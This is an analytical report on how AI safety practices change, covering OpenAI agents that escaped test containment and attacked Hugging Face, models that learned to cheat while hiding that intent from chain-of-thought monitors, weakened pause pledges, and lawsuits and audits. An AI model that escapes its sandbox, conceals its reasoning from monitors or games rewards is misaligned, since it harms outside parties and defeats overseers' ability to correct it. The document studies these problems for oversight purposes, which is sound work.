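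### Fast learning or a response to harm

One reading is that OpenAI learned quickly after July. It replaced a weak practice within weeks, while retiring MD5 certificates took years. It could move quickly because it controlled the whole system and didn't need browsers or websites to agree. The September pause is the best evidence for this reading, because OpenAI stopped valuable work over a much smaller event than those it had let pass in June.

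The other reading is that OpenAI changed only after outsiders were harmed. Its staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and had traced an attack on an internal service to ExploitGym in June. Neither discovery led the company to monitor the tests or separate the agents properly. These incidents were not demonstrated failures by the definition used here, because OpenAI kept them private, but the company already knew about them.

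The dates do not quite fit the second reading. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July, a day before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Damage to its own network was enough to prompt that decision. The larger changes came later, when the company also faced public criticism, a victim's request for computing as compensation, and new evidence of Astra's abilities. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each of these contributed.

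Harm, whether to OpenAI or to others, still explains the start of the change better than learning does, because the company had the relevant information for almost two months and addressed the underlying practice only after a serious loss. Learning better explains the months that followed, especially September. OpenAI may also have handled earlier signals well without publishing them, in which case its record before July was better than it looks.

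Further disclosures could change this judgment. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The company's slow response in May and June was a habit if many of the others were warnings that staff noticed but did not act on, and closer to an exception if staff stopped most of them early.

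## Practices adopted on a warning alone

OpenAI tightened the containment of its agents only after the agents had broken into another company's servers, but some other practices have changed while the danger was still a prediction. Browser makers now protect much of the web's traffic against quantum computers that could break older encryption, though nobody has built one yet. Some AI developers have promised not to score their models' reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI have switched on stricter safeguards for models they had not shown to be dangerous. SHA-1's retirement also came before a public failure, but those involved had already seen MD5 fail.

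### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for breaking RSA and similar encryption with a quantum computer, which can do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary one. Today's quantum computers are much too weak for this. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number that one has factored without cheating is 15, while breaking a common RSA key requires factoring a 617-digit number. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, still treats the threat as urgent because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a strong enough machine exists. A medical record sent in 2025 that has to stay private for 30 years is at risk if such a machine arrives before 2055.

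A demonstration would therefore come too late to protect anything already recorded, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an eavesdropper has stored. With SHA-1, by contrast, a browser maker could in principle have waited for the first collision and then quickly dropped the algorithm.

Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a common key size. In a 2024 survey, well over half of the experts gave at least a 50% chance that this would happen within 15 years. In June 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney cut the estimated number of qubits needed, the computer's basic units, from about 20 million to fewer than one million. If the number of qubits in quantum computers doubled every 18 months, which Cloudflare calls a wild guess, that result alone would bring the date forward from 2052 to 2045.

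NIST opened a public competition in 2016 to replace RSA and elliptic-curve methods and received 82 submissions. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Its draft transition plan, published that November, would deprecate RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. Australia chose 2030, Britain chose 2035, and the European Union chose one or the other depending on the use. In 2026 a US executive order set a migration deadline of 2030, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

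The new key agreement protected 1.8% of Cloudflare visitors' traffic in 2024, a milestone the company celebrated, and more than half by the last week of October 2025. The *Cloudflare Report* from heise online gives the share in the company's 2025 review as 52% and attributes the growth to browser updates.

These figures cover only connections between visitors and Cloudflare's network. Scans of the 100,000 most popular domains in September 2025 found that 39% supported the new method. Of the servers that host the sites of Cloudflare's customers, 3.7% supported it, so a page could be protected between Cloudflare and the visitor but not between the host server and Cloudflare.

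### Why key exchange moved before signatures

When a browser connects to a site, the two agree on a secret key while others may be listening. A browser maker and a server operator can each add the new method for agreeing on that key without consulting the other. The connection uses the new method if both sides support it and the old one otherwise. Most people got the new method in a routine update.

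Google took almost eight years to make post-quantum key exchange the default in desktop Chrome, from its first experiment in July 2016 to March 2024. The new keys take up 1,568 bytes even at the lowest security level, compared with 64 for the old ones. Some network equipment was built on the assumption that a browser's opening message would always fit into one packet, so connections with the larger keys failed. Google had to persuade the equipment's makers to fix it, and Cloudflare thinks Chrome would otherwise have switched about five years earlier.

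Early adopters also had to rely on relatively new mathematics. In 2018 Google and Cloudflare tested a method called SIKE, which researchers completely broke in 2022. In April 2024 a paper seemed to threaten the family of methods that includes ML-KEM, but experts found a mistake in it ten days later. Browsers therefore combine ML-KEM with the older method, so an attacker has to break both, whereas the operators who switched to RC4 to avoid the BEAST attack relied on RC4 alone.

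Signatures are less urgent, because a forged signature is useful only at the moment of connection. A quantum computer built in 2040 could not impersonate a bank to a customer who logged in during 2025. The replacements are also much larger. A first visit to Cloudflare's own site involves five signatures and two public keys, and switching all of them to ML-DSA would add about 15 kB, more than the 8.1 kB a server sends in total over a typical new connection. Some equipment rejects certificate chains larger than 10 kB. Cloudflare estimated that even an extra 9 kB would slow the start of a connection by about 15%, while Chrome's limit is 10%. The new key exchange had slowed it by about 4%.

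Post-quantum certificates also require more organisations to act. Certificate authorities need new signing hardware and fresh audits, and most sites would have to install two certificates, one for new browsers and one for old. In October 2025 no public website used a post-quantum certificate, and Cloudflare did not expect all browsers to trust them before 2027. Cloudflare and Google were about to test a design that replaces most of the signatures with a proof of under 800 bytes. Cloudflare's public DNS resolver now checks post-quantum signatures of 2,420 bytes in DNSSEC, according to the company's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*.

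Key exchange and signatures were subject to the same warning about quantum computers, and NIST published standards for both in the same month. Doubt about quantum computers can therefore hardly explain why post-quantum key exchange was adopted and post-quantum signatures were not. The comparison cannot separate the remaining causes, because replacing signatures was less urgent, required more resources and also depended on more parties.

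Even for key exchange, where the web has adopted a new method, browsers still accept the old one from any server that doesn't support the new one.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning sometimes contains a plan to cheat. A developer who finds one may be tempted to penalize it in training, but the penalty may remove the evidence without stopping the cheating. For example, if an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.5 points on average and a successful cheat earns 1, a penalty of 0.8 for any mention of cheating in the reasoning lowers the reward for open cheating to 0.2, less than for an honest attempt. Cheating without writing about it still earns 1.

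In March 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger reasoning model as it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the model's actions. OpenAI then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score. With a little of this training the model did better work and cheated less, but with more it kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped revealing its intention to cheat. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

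By the definition used here, a public experiment like this comes close to a demonstrated failure, so the rule against grading was not based on argument alone. But researchers deliberately produced the failure in their own model, and it had not harmed anyone outside.

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025). It called the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the researchers asked developers to measure monitorability (how well an observer can detect misconduct from the reasoning), publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding whether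 to train or release a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic say they avoid training against the chain of thought. As of autumn 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said publicly whether they do the same.

### Lapses that nobody noticed

Both companies have broken the rule by accident. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of training episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's screen, office work and some science. The error also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) lists two more cases. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI discovered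 its lapse when it built a tool to search its past training runs for this mistake.

| Models | Cause | Training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A separate technical error | About 8% for Mythos Preview |
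| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, among others | Graders had access to the reasoning | 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

The largest of these errors would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggested having someone read exactly what the scoring code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, such a sample has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For the error that affected less than 0.01% of episodes, the chance is at most 1%, so a developer would need an automatic test, such as altering the reasoning and checking whether the score changes. Redwood guessed that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also noted that Anthropic relied little on reading chains of thought in its safety argument, which may be why nobody had made sure the rule was followed.

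The harm done by the lapses is harder to judge. OpenAI found that its graders gave about the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research's reviewer said this removed about 80% of the extra concern from the news. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, if a model revealed an undesirable goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, that would be 0.0015% of all attempts, or about one in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, but its own percentages imply this one.) A training run may be long enough for even a penalty this rare to teach the model something. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the models had learned to leave out signs of undesirable goals, and added that a reader who distrusted OpenAI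 would not find the published evidence convincing.

In its earlier post on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI had not always done so, but didn't know this at the time. Outside specialists can't tell whether a company follows this rule, and the company can't tell either unless it deliberately searches for violations.

### Monitorability fell anyway

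In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale the company then used, did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Nine months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, whose documentation described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

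According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because a monitor might also raise fewer warnings when the text it reads is less revealing.

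Accidental grading does not seem to be the main cause. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reported concern about the model's design. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki had signed the 2025 paper, and Redwood was also represented among its signatories.

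In November, Pachocki and his colleagues published a fuller study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that better basic training and some design changes help a model reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can give it more control over what it writes. The measures are imperfect, but the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. A developer could therefore fully obey the rule against grading the chain of thought and still lose much of the monitoring ability the rule was meant to protect.

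OpenAI measured the decline and published the results, as the position paper recommended. It has also released many of its tests so that other developers can report comparable results. The paper also made a more demanding recommendation, that developers weigh monitorability against capability. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline and used more computing power for monitoring, a practice it had already extended after July. It does not say in its overview whether it considered a less capable model that would have been easier to monitor. So far the warning has led to a rule that imposes little burden and a good deal of measurement, but no developer is known to have given up a more capable model to keep its reasoning readable.

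### Safeguards switched on before proof of danger

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Test results are rarely clear near the capability thresholds that trigger extra protections, so a company has to decide what to do when it is unsure whether a model has crossed one.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of measures called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter controls against theft of the weights. Its framework required these measures for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar approach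 with ChatGPT agent in July, treating it as "High" in biological and chemical capability while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Nobody is known to have used either company's models to make such a weapon, so these safeguards are a clear example of action without a demonstrated failure. The reasoning behind them is that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify the expense. For example, if safeguards cost $10 million and going without them when they are needed would cause $10 billion of harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that they are needed is above 0.1%. A company that waited for proof would be treating a false alarm as if it were as costly as a catastrophe.

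But other people would bear most of the $10 billion cost, and companies often neglect such costs. The frameworks changed companies' incentives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A company that could not rule out the danger had to either release the product with safeguards or hold it back while it ran more tests. Safeguards were probably cheaper, especially with competitors about to release their own products. That makes the decisions less selfless than they look, but it is also evidence that rules written in advance are useful, at least while the company keeps them.

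### Conditions the cases share

The table separates key exchange from signatures because they faced the same threat with such different results.

| Practice | Cost | Who had to act | Replacement | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum key exchange | Connections start about 4% slower | A few browser makers and large server operators, then everyone else through updates | Standard since 2024, combined with the old method | Yes, for any browser or public site |
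| Post-quantum signatures | About 15 kB more per new connection | Browser makers, certificate authorities and websites | Standard since 2024, but bulky | Yes, from a site's certificate |
| No grading of reasoning | Some checking, and the loss of a training signal | One developer at a time | None needed | Hardly |
| Precautionary safeguards | Filters, security staff and some refused harmless requests | One developer at a time | Developed before release | Partly, by testing the filters |

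In each successful case, a few organisations could make the change for everyone who used their products. They had a workable alternative or only had to refrain from doing something, and they could keep selling the same product. Post-quantum signatures lack most of these advantages, as did the protocols that kept using MD5.

The people who gave the warnings were also close to the decisions. Engineers at Google and Cloudflare tested the new encryption and then switched it on. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the position paper, and Anthropic's own staff wrote the framework that triggered ASL-3. Morton Thiokol's engineers knew as much about their seals as anyone but had no say in the launch.

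Some of these practices are easy to check and others are not, so ease of checking can't have been necessary for adoption. It may matter more for maintaining a practice. With the tool in Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, anyone can check a website's encryption in seconds, but the accidental grading of reasoning during training went unnoticed through several models. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI may help a little. According to TNW, developers who sign it must give regulators a report on each model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Those samples could show how a model behaves, but they would not show whether a grader had read its reasoning during training.

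These cases refute the claim that only failures bring change, since one counterexample is enough. But they provide almost no evidence of how often a warning leads to action. Even if three warnings chosen at random had all led to action, the true share could plausibly be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three would still lead to action about one time in twenty. These cases are also not a random sample, since they are known largely because somebody acted on the warning.

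## Withdrawn safety commitments and outside enforcement

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI applied extra safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous, because their safety frameworks called for it. But companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and by April 2025 both had allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a rival was less careful. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop development whenever its protections were inadequate. Courts, regulators and outside assessors can check or punish some of what developers do, though most of these powers are new.

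### What the first framework promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that showed early signs of acting autonomously or that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

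The policy worked in three steps:

1. During training, Anthropic would test each model for signs that it was approaching the next level.
2. If it found them, it would put that level's security in place before training further, and that level's protections against misuse before releasing the model.
3. If it could not do so in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

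According to a footnote, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did, since this reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies later adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

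### How the promises changed

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, allowing itself to lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a summary calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the pledge unconditional.

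OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Under its own conditions, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning above the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for political disinformation voluntary.

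OpenAI's fourth condition sets a minimum that depends on its least careful rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100. If a company scored 80 and a rival scored 40, the company could drop to 41 and still be more protective. The condition that OpenAI announce the change is more useful, because outsiders would at least know that it had lowered its standards and could ask why.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections. Most of the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following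 them unilaterally".

An appendix still requires delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
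- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

Neither rule applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The 2023 footnote was written for this situation. In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. But because this is a freedom and not a promise, outsiders can hardly accuse the company of breaking its word if it doesn't pause.

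In return, Anthropic agreed to publish more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and grades itself on.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on the whole industry. It says that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The race model described earlier gives this some support, since a team that alone becomes more careful is less likely to win. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was warning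 about what its pledge could lead to, and it dropped the pledge before anyone had shown it failing.

How good the argument is depends on the type of harm. Suppose a careless rival's model already creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a second company is about to release an equally dangerous one. If the danger is that terrorists will use a model to make a weapon, the second release may add very little, because they could have used the first. If the danger is that each company might lose control of its own agents, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to

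1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The second company has then nearly doubled the risk, and it is responsible for that increase. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of how OpenAI ran its tests, and another company's carelessness would not have excused OpenAI.

Version 3.0 partly accounts for this. Anthropic must report the absolute level of risk, even when it thinks its own contribution is small. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, must both approve the report.

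The second argument is that the old thresholds did not work well. They gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, since crossing it would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. In early February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one such threshold because it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the duty to make a case that a model that crossed it was safe.

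A critic could fairly say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models reached it. Anthropic could answer that a threshold offers no protection if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. It had also voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which suggests it was not trying to hide a problem. Still, Anthropic had foreseen how demanding the old policy could be. When it announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the ASL-4 measures might depend on unsolved research problems and that the system implicitly required temporary pauses in training.

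Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought a company that stopped work would send the public and governments a much stronger signal than one that published a worrying report and kept going. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports. And if regulation was the only solution, they thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

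They came to accept the change because the alternatives seemed worse. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and using its exception instead would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. An honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. But Anthropic could have been honest and still promised more. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, which would cost little and would not depend on what competitors did.

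### Revising a rule or abandoning it

Not every change to a framework is a retreat. A company that replaces a bad test with a better one has revised its practice, much as browser makers did when they replaced SHA-1. It has abandoned the practice if nothing new does the old rule's job. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes, so outsiders can sort them:

| Change | Problem Anthropic described | What replaced the old rule | Assessment |
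|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests every six months, up from three | Short deadlines left less time for thorough testing | The same duty, less often | Revision |
| March 2025: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels | A promise to reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | Partly abandoned |
| May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Misuse is more likely through tricking a model than stealing it | Nothing | Narrowed |
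| February 2026: entry-level researcher threshold removed | Judgments had become too subjective | A higher threshold and regular Risk Reports | Partly abandoned |
| February 2026: pause pledge dropped | A lone pause might help careless rivals | Delays in two situations, and more reporting | Abandoned |

The 2024 revision is the easiest to defend because Anthropic had tried the rule and could describe what went wrong. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the extra time had improved the tests. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the results might have understated what the model could do.

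The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. Its reasoning is plausible, since few employees could steal a model and the main threat at that level was many users getting around the filters. But a company could also find that argument convincing because it was under pressure to release a product.

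Dropping the pause pledge differs from both, because Anthropic had never tried pausing. It had learned from experience that measuring dangerous abilities and building strong security were harder than expected. Those difficulties are a reason to change the thresholds or the required measures, but they do not show that pausing would fail.

### The Future of Life Institute's assessment

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause if their systems approached specified dangers. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

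Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on published policies, research and news reports, and a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta was fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute wants much stricter control of AI, and several of its reviewers agree, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gave dire warnings at a UN conference that week. The reviewers' grades are opinions, and a panel with other priorities might have graded the companies differently. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Anthropic's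 documents plainly support the finding. OpenAI's clause supports it less strongly, because it permits weaker safeguards under certain conditions but does not itself remove any.

The four companies that weakened their pledges were also the four highest ranked. Counting only broken promises would make the most secretive developers look the most reliable, because a company that never promised to pause has no promise to withdraw.

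### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September. Anthropic's pause came six months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so a company can evidently do so without a pledge in force.

OpenAI's September pause also weakens the claim that it is impractical for one company to stop alone, since OpenAI halted training of its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the pause lasted only 11 days. Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic might have had to wait months or years for protections that nobody yet knew how to build, and the companies' conduct in 2026 provides little evidence of whether either would accept such a long delay.

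The pauses also had a different trigger from the pledges, which were meant to stop development when tests showed that a model might be dangerous, before it did any harm. Most of the pauses followed an actual breach. In August OpenAI was also responding to signs that Astra might reach the "critical" level in its framework, so written thresholds still had some influence. But a promise to stop matters most before anything has gone wrong, when no victim is asking questions and managers can easily persuade themselves to continue.

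### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks.

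The state makes two claims, neither under a law written for AI. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. In its complaint, the state also objects to an externality, that other people have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments.

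Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a million misled users, at $2,500 per user, each defendant's penalty would be $2.5 billion. The method of counting therefore matters far more than the $2,500 rate, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the rate or the count.

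CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its efforts since July to understand and address its agents' behaviour. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that these included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, which gives the reply some support, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control.

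The court has not ruled on any of this, and at least one detail in the complaint is open to dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. But OpenAI's technical report states that staff had already begun stopping the tests in response to an alert about the company's own network, though this was more than a week after the attack began.

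The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has revealed. Bonta's office sent the company an investigative subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. It might then learn why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which so far only OpenAI has been able to explain.

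A suit like this could also lead other companies to promise less and count incidents less carefully, because the state is using OpenAI's public assurances and the company's own count of incidents as evidence against it. A law requiring every developer to publish its safety policy and report serious incidents would reduce that temptation.

### Inspection by invitation

Days after the suit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro reports what each will examine:

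- Apollo Research: whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR: alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce: what OpenAI's own tests of a model's behaviour after training miss.
- Goodfire: what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults, though it will also publish results.

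Depending on the work, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and talk to the engineers responsible. The Future of Life Institute had much less to go on, since it relied mostly on public documents. Assessors with this access could find a problem like the accidental grading of reasoning, which outsiders can't see. They can publish what they find, but they can't fine OpenAI or stop a release. OpenAI also chose the assessors and the subjects they assess.

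OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

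Anthropic's written rules for outside review are stricter. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they should not be teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. However, version 3.0 requires a review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the danger. Anthropic decides which models count as highly capable. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewer, so the executives who wrote a report no longer have sole control over who checks it.

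### What the law can compel

Audit laws such as Illinois's are meant to require inspections, rather than leave developers to decide whether to invite them. As with the Common Criteria, the value of these laws will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a safety framework binding. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may still weaken its framework without penalty, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

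Companies have also begun to separate their legal obligations from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the Californian law and the European code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. This makes it clearer what regulators can enforce, but it also lets a company weaken its voluntary policy without changing the one that regulators check.

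The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test a model itself and, if necessary, require access to its source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026.

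| Who can act | On what evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under general law | Public statements, subpoenas and testimony | Court orders, loss of profits, and $2,500 per violation |
| California's attorney general, under the AI law | The published framework and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| European Commission | Documents and its own tests of the model | Up to 3% of worldwide sales, or withdrawal of the model |
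| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever access OpenAI grants | An unfavourable public report |
| Signatories of the White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | None in law |
| Card companies, through banks | Security scans and assessments | Fines, or loss of the right to take cards |

### A deadline enforced by contract

The card companies at the bottom of the table were enforcing security rules on other businesses long before anyone regulated AI. Visa, Mastercard and others set up a council that writes a security standard for anyone who handles card payments. Banks put the standard into their contracts with shops, and a shop that breaks it may have to pay fines or stop taking cards. This enforcement doesn't depend on a legislature passing a law, and shops can't rewrite the standard for themselves.

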